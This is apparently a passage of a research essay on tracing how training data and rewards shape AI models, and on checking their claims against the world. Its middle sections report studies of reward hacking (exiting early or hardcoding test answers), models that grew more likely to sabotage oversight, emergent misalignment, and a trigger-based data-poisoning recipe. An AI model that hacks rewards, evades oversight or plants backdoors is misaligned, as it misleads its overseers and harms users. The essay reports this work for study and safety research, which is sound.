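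The older methods score low partly because of chance. MAGIC predicts what would have happened in one run with the same random choices, while most methods predict an average over many runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, obtained by averaging estimates from ten models and retraining five times on each portion of the data.

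MAGIC is accurate, but each question takes three to five times as much computing as the original training. For a model that took three months to train, one question would occupy the same computers for at least nine months. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing needed by combining many questions in each backward pass, but the language model they tested had only 92 million weights. MAGIC also needs the intermediate states of training, so someone who downloads only a finished model can use the method on their own fine-tuning but not on the developer's earlier training.

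Looking for a group of influential examples in a limited stage of training is more practical. Quirke and colleagues took one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained without text on biological weapons, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them from a dataset of hazardous text. They then used MAGIC to find the 10% of those tokens that contributed most to the model's score on biosecurity questions. Retraining without them raised the model's error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. This is good evidence that MAGIC found data that mattered. However, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 75,000 times as many tokens as this fine-tuning used.

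Tracing a fact to its sources is also harder when many documents repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught models invented facts and varied how many documents supported each one. With one document per fact, an attribution method called TRAK found about 90% of the supporting documents, but with 50 it found fewer than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Scoring only the most relevant words in each document, with a different measure of error, improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

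The leave-one-out definition has a problem that better scoring doesn't remove. If 50 web pages give the same wrong dose, removing any one of them leaves 49, so each page has an effect close to zero even though the 50 together caused the error. An investigator has to guess which pages belong together before testing them as a group.

The effects of rewards are even harder to trace, because an answer that earns a reward changes what the model tries next. *RL-IF* (2026) estimated how much individual attempts influenced simulated robots trained by reward. The effect of any single attempt was so small compared with chance variation that the tests also had to remove 4,096 records at a time.

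### The same answers can teach different lessons

Smaller-scale experiments can compare whole training histories. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer requests for Python code with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset had 6,000 examples.

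Betley's team also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but had users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set of models became broadly misaligned. A reviewer who read only the replies could not have told the second dataset from the harmful one.

Later work made the result less clear-cut. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked the models trained on the teaching data the usual test questions, but added phrases about preparing material for a class. With these phrases, GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o models only 0.3%. Without them, the GPT-4.1 models almost never gave such answers. Models trained on secure code almost never did so with or without the phrases. The teaching context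 in the training data therefore did not always prevent the trait, and in GPT-4.1 it also affected when the trait appeared.

The order of training seems to matter too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. When they asked it to answer in the form of a Python string, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.4% without that instruction. They trained another GPT-4o model on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Given the same instruction, that model produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in more than order, but a list of the datasets would not have been enough to predict the gap.

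The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers during training also produced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment in all four model families it tested, including a Qwen model with 397 billion weights.

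Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after training. They found a feature that was most active on text in the voice of morally bad characters. Pushing the original GPT-4o's activations towards this "toxic persona" feature made it misaligned, while pushing a misaligned model's activations away from it reduced the misalignment. This is causal evidence about the mechanism, but someone who had only the finished model would still not know which data had strengthened the feature.

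### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on models that had learned to do this in Anthropic's own training environments for coding, and had also become misaligned in other ways. The researchers then changed the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this substantially reduced the wider misalignment. A plausible explanation is that a model learns it is the kind of system that breaks rules when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission to cheat.

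*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. The experiment used 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The model could get a reward by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The prompt included hints about both tricks. A control group trained in a version of the environment where neither trick worked.

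The experiment also tested giving the permission through training documents. Before the reward training, the model was trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment. The same message may therefore have different effects depending on whether it appears in the prompt or in earlier training data.

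There is also evidence that cheating doesn't always spread so widely. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A model can also still show a trait after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt telling it to do so. When they repeated that prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had written the false training answers itself, and to 21.6% if another model had written them.

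### Traits that travel through harmless-looking data

Sometimes a reader could study all the training examples and find nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied what they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and gave answers such as "Purrfect!", although the data never mentioned cats.

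Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model, but not when teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. If this is right, a different training method might prevent it. The paper studied only models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is less certain for the GPT models.

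An inspector who knew only that the training data consisted of numbers would have no reason to check the model for anything related to cats. With a training record that identified the teacher model and included its instructions, the inspector would at least know where to look.

Data poisoning is different because anyone who finds the harmful examples can recognize them. An attacker adds documents that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

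Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

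Someone who read a sample of the data would almost certainly miss this. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains about 260 million documents. A person who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter could probably catch random gibberish, but a more careful attacker could write documents that read like ordinary text.

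Anthropic, which took part in the study, stresses that the backdoors were simple and the behaviour low-stakes. The main experiments stopped at 13 billion weights, so they don't show that 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model. In a separate experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and GPT-3.5 models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success also depended largely on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

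Attribution starts from a behaviour that needs explaining, so it is little help against a backdoor that nobody has noticed. Once someone discovers the trigger, a simple text search of the training data may be enough to find the documents that caused it.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company traced an odd habit in its own products. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

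Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

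The instructions could explain some of this, but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked at the reward training. The team used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

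This reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. The team tracked these mentions during training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

OpenAI also described how the habit could have reinforced itself. The reward made playful answers more common, and some of them mentioned goblins. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to produce the same words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

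OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to keep goblins out of its responses.

The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is strong but indirect. A reward that favoured goblins, a matching rise during training and a later model that kept the habit without the personality are all consistent with it. OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, a comparison that would have tested the explanation directly and shown how much of the rise the reward caused. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, groups the case with emergent misalignment because in both,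 a change to one tendency unintentionally altered another.

### What an outside investigator would have needed

An outsider could have taken the first steps. Users had already noticed the creatures, and anyone could have asked each available version and personality the same questions and counted the goblins. The later steps depended on material that only OpenAI had.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Could an outsider get it? |
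|---|---|---|
| Goblins became more common after GPT-5.1 | Word counts from real use, by model version | Partly, by testing old and new versions |
| The Nerdy personality produced most of them | Word counts by personality | Partly, by testing each personality |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creatures | Answers from training, with their scores from each reward | No |
| The habit spread beyond the personality | Answers from successive stages of training, with and without the Nerdy instructions | No |
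| Later data could have reinforced the habit | The fine-tuning data, with a record of which model wrote each answer | No |

The total score for each answer would not have been enough to trace the trait to its cause, because the Nerdy reward was one of several and the others could have hidden its effect. A published data summary like the one for GPT-6 Astra would not have helped either, since it leaves out the rewards.

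The investigator would also have needed a symptom that was easy to search for. "Goblin" is a rare word with few ordinary uses in a chatbot's answers. If a reward had instead made a medical assistant recommend doses 5% too high, searching for a particular word would not have revealed the error. The investigator would have had to compare many recommended doses with a reliable reference before looking for a cause.

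OpenAI could have let an outside investigator test the Nerdy reward without handing over the model's weights or training data. The investigator could have written several hundred pairs of answers that differed only in whether a metaphor mentioned a goblin, and OpenAI could have returned the reward's score for each answer. If the goblin versions scored consistently higher, the investigator would have confirmed the bias. To find out whether that bias caused the model's habit of mentioning goblins, OpenAI could then have trained a small model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, and let the investigator count how often each version mentioned goblins.

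## Checking a model's claims against the world

An investigator who suspects that an AI medical assistant recommends doses 5% too high needs something to compare those doses with. The investigator could use drug labels, specialists or blood tests, but these sometimes disagree, and any of them can be wrong. The investigator also has to decide what to test for, because people who call an AI system "grounded" can mean at least three things.

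### Three meanings of grounding

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "grounding" for the link between a symbol and what it refers to. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings through things outside the symbols, and argues that a program could do this by acting in a purely digital environment. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, that grounded knowledge comes from continuous experience of acting in the world. Animals learn this way, whereas AI developers usually start with text and add other kinds of data.

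Developers who connect models to documents use a more modest definition, calling an answer grounded if a source supports it. According to Marchal and colleagues, tests of AI research assistants still mostly check for this support. They want evaluators to also check whether a model is grounded in another sense, with knowledge and answers that stay accurate as the world changes. If a model learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should also update what it says about the church's views.

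A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose the dosing assistant retrieves a fluorouracil label from 2025 and accurately reports its advice that doctors consider a genetic test. The assistant's words refer to the right drug and the right test, and its source supports the answer, but the advice has been out of date since February 2026. Another assistant might give the current advice without citing a source.

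### Auditing a claim that a system is grounded

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose a way to measure the link between symbols and things. The auditor first declares a standard, which includes the correct meanings and a way to measure departures from them. The audit then produces a profile of several measurements rather than a single grade.

The main example is a small program that moves around a ten-by-ten plane. Each command gives a landmark's colour and a direction, so RED WEST means the point one unit west of the red landmark. Training covered six of the eight possible commands. A command succeeds if the program ends up within 0.5 of the target.

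| Clause | What the auditor asks | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|
| G0, authenticity | Does the mechanism belong to the system, and did the system's own learning produce it? | Yes to both |
| G1, preservation | Does each single word have the right meaning? | Largest error 0.098 |
| G2a, correlational faithfulness | Do combinations of words have the right meaning? | Seven of eight commands succeeded; largest error 0.580 |
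| G2b, etiological faithfulness | Does the mechanism contribute to success now, and did training keep it for that reason? | Disabling it ended all seven successes; the reason training kept it is unknown |
| G3, robustness | How far does a meaning move when something disturbs the system? | Up to 0.840 for a disturbance of size 0.5 |
| G4, compositionality | Does the system combine its own meanings by the declared rule, and do new combinations work? | One of the two new commands succeeded |

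The failure was on RED WEST, one of the two commands left out of training. The program had learned both words well enough that adding its own meanings for them would have given a point inside the target area, but it combined them incorrectly. A dosing assistant could fail in the same way if it gave correct doses for children and for patients with kidney failure, but a bad dose for a child with kidney failure. Testing each topic separately would miss this error.

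A mechanism is weakly authentic if it operates inside the system, even if an engineer wrote it by hand or copied it from another model. It is strongly authentic if it also came from the system's own learning or evolution, which includes learning from a teacher model's answers but not copying the teacher's weights. If an auditor trains a probe to read kidney function from a model's activations, the probe is part of the measuring equipment, so the auditor cannot attribute the probe's interpretation to the model.

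Quigley and Maynard ask about acquisition partly to assign that credit correctly. Some philosophers also hold that a mechanism's history helps determine what it means, and the audit records that history without settling whether they are right. The strong grade itself matters little to a hospital, since copied weights give the same doses as the originals.

It is more useful to ask why training kept a mechanism. Training may have kept an assistant's dosing mechanism because it predicted either what doctors write or what happens to patients. A mechanism kept for the first reason would give different answers from one kept for the second only where doctors are wrong, as with the two reporters in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. To find out which reason applies, researchers would have to retrain the model with different rewards or disable the mechanism at successive stages of training. A test on the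 finished model can show only that the mechanism contributes now, so Quigley and Maynard left this part of their own example uncertified.

The whole profile depends on the standard the auditor declares. If that standard contains a wrong dose, an assistant that gives the right dose will appear to be wrong.

### Measuring confidence

A model that is sometimes wrong is much safer to use if its confidence is low on the answers it gets wrong. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a dosing assistant forecasts, for each of ten patients, the chance that the next blood test will show the drug within its target range.

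| Forecast | Patients | Within range | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If *p*ᵢ is the forecast for patient *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the level was within range and 0 if it was not, then

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here it is (0.85 + 1.40)/10 = 0.225. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

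Calibration error compares each level of confidence with the share of forecasts at that level that came true. The assistant said 90% and was right 80% of the time, then said 60% and was right 40% of the time. Weighting the two gaps by the number of patients gives

½ × |0.9 − 0.8| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The two measures can rank assistants differently. Six of the ten patients were within range, so an assistant that said 60% for everyone would have a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than 0.225. That assistant would be no help in deciding which patients to worry about. An auditor should therefore ask for both figures.

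Ten forecasts can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are far too few to judge an assistant. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes five forecasts at 90% has about a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong.

### Why common tests reward guessing

Many tests of factual knowledge ignore confidence and count only right answers. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

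In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading helps hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, persist. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

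Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation of how hallucinations begin. Pre-training teaches a model what text is likely, but some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, for example. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, a base model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. One assumption is that the base model is well calibrated. The result does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a developer can train a model to decline to answer.

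They propose telling the model, in the instructions for each question, how confident it needs to be. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the confidence threshold, *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt this scoring rule, because another specialised hallucination test would do little while the leading tests still reward guesses.

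The rule rewards a model for admitting uncertainty, but it doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. Someone also has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect the real harm it would cause, but they consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on how the model is used. A hospital testing a single product could come closer, since it can estimate the harm a wrong dose would cause.

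The SimpleQA models are now several generations old, and newer ones recall far more. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Astra found it harder to judge what it does not know. Of the four problems it failed to solve, it wrongly rejected two as impossible.

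### Proofs, forecasts, laboratory tests and answer keys

All these measures need someone or something to decide which answers are right. Four common referees differ in the claims they can settle.

| Referee | What it can settle | How errors get in |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
| Forecast of a future event | Whether stated probabilities match what happened | Few questions, short time spans |
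| Laboratory test | What happened in the cases measured | Bad samples, or no comparison group |
| Expert answer key | Questions that specialists can already answer | Mistakes in the key, the question or the marking |

Proof checkers give the most certainty. Chandra and colleagues list the "dying percolation conjecture" among the important open problems that AI agents have solved. Imagine an endless grid in which each link is open with probability *p*. Let θ(*p*) be the chance that a given point belongs to an infinite connected cluster of open links. Below a critical value *p*_c there is no such cluster, and above it there is one. The conjecture concerned the critical value itself, and the proof establishes that

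θ(*p*_c) = 0

in every dimension from two upwards. There is a version of the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. People do have to read the definitions and confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. For the dosing assistant, a proof could establish that its software applies a formula correctly, but not that the formula describes a patient's kidneys.

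Forecasting tests a model's knowledge on questions about future events, whose outcomes can't be in its training data or known to experts in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares AI forecasters with professionals in a series called FutureEval. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

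The summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. That does not prove the teams were equal, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate contest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections deserve attention. Contests like Metaculus's use short-term questions, which limits what they show about longer forecasts. An AI that follows market prices will also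 move when the market overreacts. A bot could score well by copying a market, so a good score is evidence about the whole system, including its sources, more than about what the model itself knows. Good Judgment also says Metaculus reported that its professionals led "by a large margin" in every contest, but this conflicts with the spring and summer 2026 results.

Laboratory tests are the natural way to check a drug dose. Staff have to draw the blood at the right time, and the result covers only the dose the patient received, so a hospital that wants to know whether the assistant improves dosing has to compare groups of patients. Suppose 90% of patients reach the target range under ordinary care and 95% would with the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 435 patients in each group. This comparison is slow, but its result does not depend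 on any expert's opinion about the correct dose.

Checking answers against a key is quick and inexpensive, and most published scores depend on it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had specialists review six physics tests. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer, 95 from the marking, and only 19 from the models. One automatic marker gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same number. One question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

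For four of the six tests, the specialists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. That selection overrepresents bad questions, so the totals do not mean that 94% of all recorded errors are false. It also misses questions where the model gave a wrong answer that matched a wrong key. Still, on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely quoted test, the team had to discard 86 of 202 questions. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed keys can penalise correct reasoning and reinforce mistakes.

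### When the model was right and the experts were wrong

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists to write problems in their own fields, with checkable answers that were hard to guess and couldn't be looked up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team converted the answers into numbers to avoid arguments over notation. With web access, GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of under $3 each.

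Astra's score looked lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. The team then examined those answers more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems. In each case, the expert's solution contained a subtle error. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions.

The test of shared reality is what independent people can check, and expert opinion is only a good first guess. The experts changed their answers because they could redo the calculation and find the error. If shared reality meant whatever experts currently believe, the first marking would have been final, and a developer could have trained the model to reproduce the experts' mistakes.

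As models improve, their disagreements with an answer key become stronger evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose 10% of the key's answers are wrong and the model's errors are unrelated to the key's. If the model is wrong half the time, it is right and the key is wrong in about 9% of their disagreements. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, that share rises to about 66%. The errors are related if the model and the experts who wrote the key learned from the same faulty textbook, and then both may give the same wrong answer.

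This doesn't justify accepting a model's answer in place of an expert's. Weaker models in the same study made errors a specialist would have spotted at once, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. The experts also rechecked their work because a model had disagreed with them, so any mistakes Astra shared with them may still be in the answer key. It would be fairer to give a third specialist both solutions without saying which came from the model, and to recheck some of the questions on which the model and the experts agreed.

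A matching number is also weaker evidence than a sound argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of derivations in theoretical physics, starts from the premise that numerical agreement alone does not make an argument valid. When models in that study could use computing tools, they made far fewer calculation errors but about as many conceptual ones. A model could therefore give the correct dose for the standard patient using reasoning that fails for a different patient.

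### Who may set the answer key

A physicist who doubts a reference answer can redo the calculation, but many questions that people put to AI systems can't be checked this way, because the evidence is incomplete or the answer depends partly on values. How often a given dose of cefepime harms the nervous system is a factual question, but how much of that risk to accept for a better chance of curing an infection is a value judgment. Anyone who writes an answer key with one correct dose has already made that judgment. A speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a digital team in Taiwan's government, asked about AI systems, "when it makes mistakes, who gets to correct those mistakes?"

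A July 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

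The demand to acknowledge uncertainty is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, and an agency could test it with the measures above. Neutrality is much harder to test, and the order is not neutral about it. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and includes in it concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People disagree politically about both, but psychologists and economists also study them with experiments and data. An official who classed every such finding as ideology would be deciding a factual question by definition rather than by evidence.

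China's rules apply more widely because they cover services offered to the public. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. In a 2024 technical document, a national standards committee turned the requirements into a test. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

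These limits on refusals show that a government can specify in numbers when a model should answer. But the same test combines accuracy with political acceptability, so you can't tell from a pass which of the two the model achieved. If an accurate account of an event that thousands of people witnessed counts as unacceptable, a model can score higher by being less informative about it. The American order affects a narrower set of products, and a company can still sell a different model to everyone else. In both countries, though, the government decides what counts as fact and what counts as ideology.

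Other proposals would spread that authority more widely. Writing about education in *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to leaving it with companies, which have no procedure for settling disputed claims about knowledge. They propose an Open Cognitive Graph, a public map of concepts and the relations between them. It shows, for example, which ideas a student must understand before others and which misunderstandings are common. Each entry records who contributed it, what evidence supports it and when someone last validated it. An AI system can suggest entries, but experts accept, change or reject them, and the graph keeps their disagreements visible. It has a shared trunk for what the community agrees on and branches for alternatives.

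For drug doses, such a graph could show a pharmacist that two respected references disagree and why, which a single answer key would hide. However, correcting the graph corrects a model's answers only if the model uses the graph, and Ong and colleagues suspected that models sometimes rely on their training over a retrieved document. An open graph also needs people to maintain it, and an organised group could try to take control of it.

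Marchal and colleagues note that society has no single set of goals for knowledge. For example, some people would accept almost any speech, while others would restrict harmful speech. They suggest that people who cannot agree on answers may still agree on a procedure. In their view, it should be transparent, accountable, open to revision and not controlled by one owner. They also propose public logs of significant model updates and retracted answers, and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural material that libraries and universities would protect.

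### Public standards and official truth

Without a public standard, each developer chooses its own questions, writes its own answer key and reports its own score. Hospitals cannot compare two products, and a patient has no agreed measure to cite after a bad dose. Drug labels show that a public authority can maintain such a standard reasonably well. The FDA publishes each label with its date, and it changed the fluorouracil warning when it judged that the evidence required a change. A standard for dosing assistants could work similarly, and it would give small hospitals a test they could not afford to write themselves.

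An official answer key can be wrong and still determine what every model learns. Developers train towards the tests they have to pass, so an error in a compulsory test would spread to competing products that might otherwise have disagreed and exposed it. A private answer key can also spread errors if enough developers use it, but a government can punish those who depart from its version. The temptation to misuse an answer key is greatest where the facts embarrass the people who control it. For example, a model that detected harm from a government health programme might fail a truthfulness test written by the department that runs the programme.

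A standard is safer when it covers only claims that outsiders can check and keeps value judgements separate. For cefepime, it could list the measured risks and benefits of each dose and leave the choice to doctors and patients. Where good sources conflict, the answer key could accept any dose in the disputed range, or give full marks to a model that describes the disagreement. The body that runs the standard could publish its evidence, keep every earlier version, and answer challenges by a fixed date. A developer whose model gave a different dose from the key could submit the cases to specialists who did not write the key, and they would recheck the dose without knowing which answer was official.

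## How a model's knowledge comes apart from the world

A fair answer key can show that a model's answer is wrong, but not why. Sometimes the facts changed after training, as with the fluorouracil label. Other causes are harder to notice because they lie in how people and AI systems write, reward and use information. A model may pick up errors from other models' output, from users who like being told they are right, or from websites written to mislead it. Its forecasts may change the events they describe, and a group of AI agents may rely on something that one of them made up.

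### Training on other models' output

Models can get worse from one generation to the next when each generation trains on text or images that earlier ones produced. Researchers call this model collapse. In the simplest case, which involves no neural network, suppose the dose that patients need follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ². A program estimates the mean and variance from *n* real patients, discards the real data, generates *n* imaginary patients from its estimates, and then estimates the mean and variance again from those.

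Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the values that make the data most probable. For the variance, this is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average:

E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/*n*) σ²

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*n*, so after *k* rounds a fraction (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ is left. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The loss mainly affects unusual patients. Originally, about one patient in 370 was at least three standard deviations from the average. If the mean has not moved, only about one in 1.4 million is that far from it under the shrunken curve.

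The 37% is an average pulled up by a few lucky runs, and the median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that it does not prevent collapse. The random errors multiply, so a variance that falls by half and then grows by half ends at 75% of where it began. Large samples greatly slow the process. With a million samples and without the correction, the expected variance would take a million rounds to fall to 37%.

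Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text and then on its own output for several generations. The model got worse at predicting real text. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued writing about architecture, but by the fifth generation it wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the model got only slightly worse.

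That detail became the main reply to the warning. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers rarely throw old data away. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Error rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the output was added to it. For a simple linear model, they could show why. If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times as much. If data accumulates, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much, and the total never exceeds

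1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first round. The largest of their language models had 125 million weights, and error still crept upwards in their image models. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment did not start from human writing.

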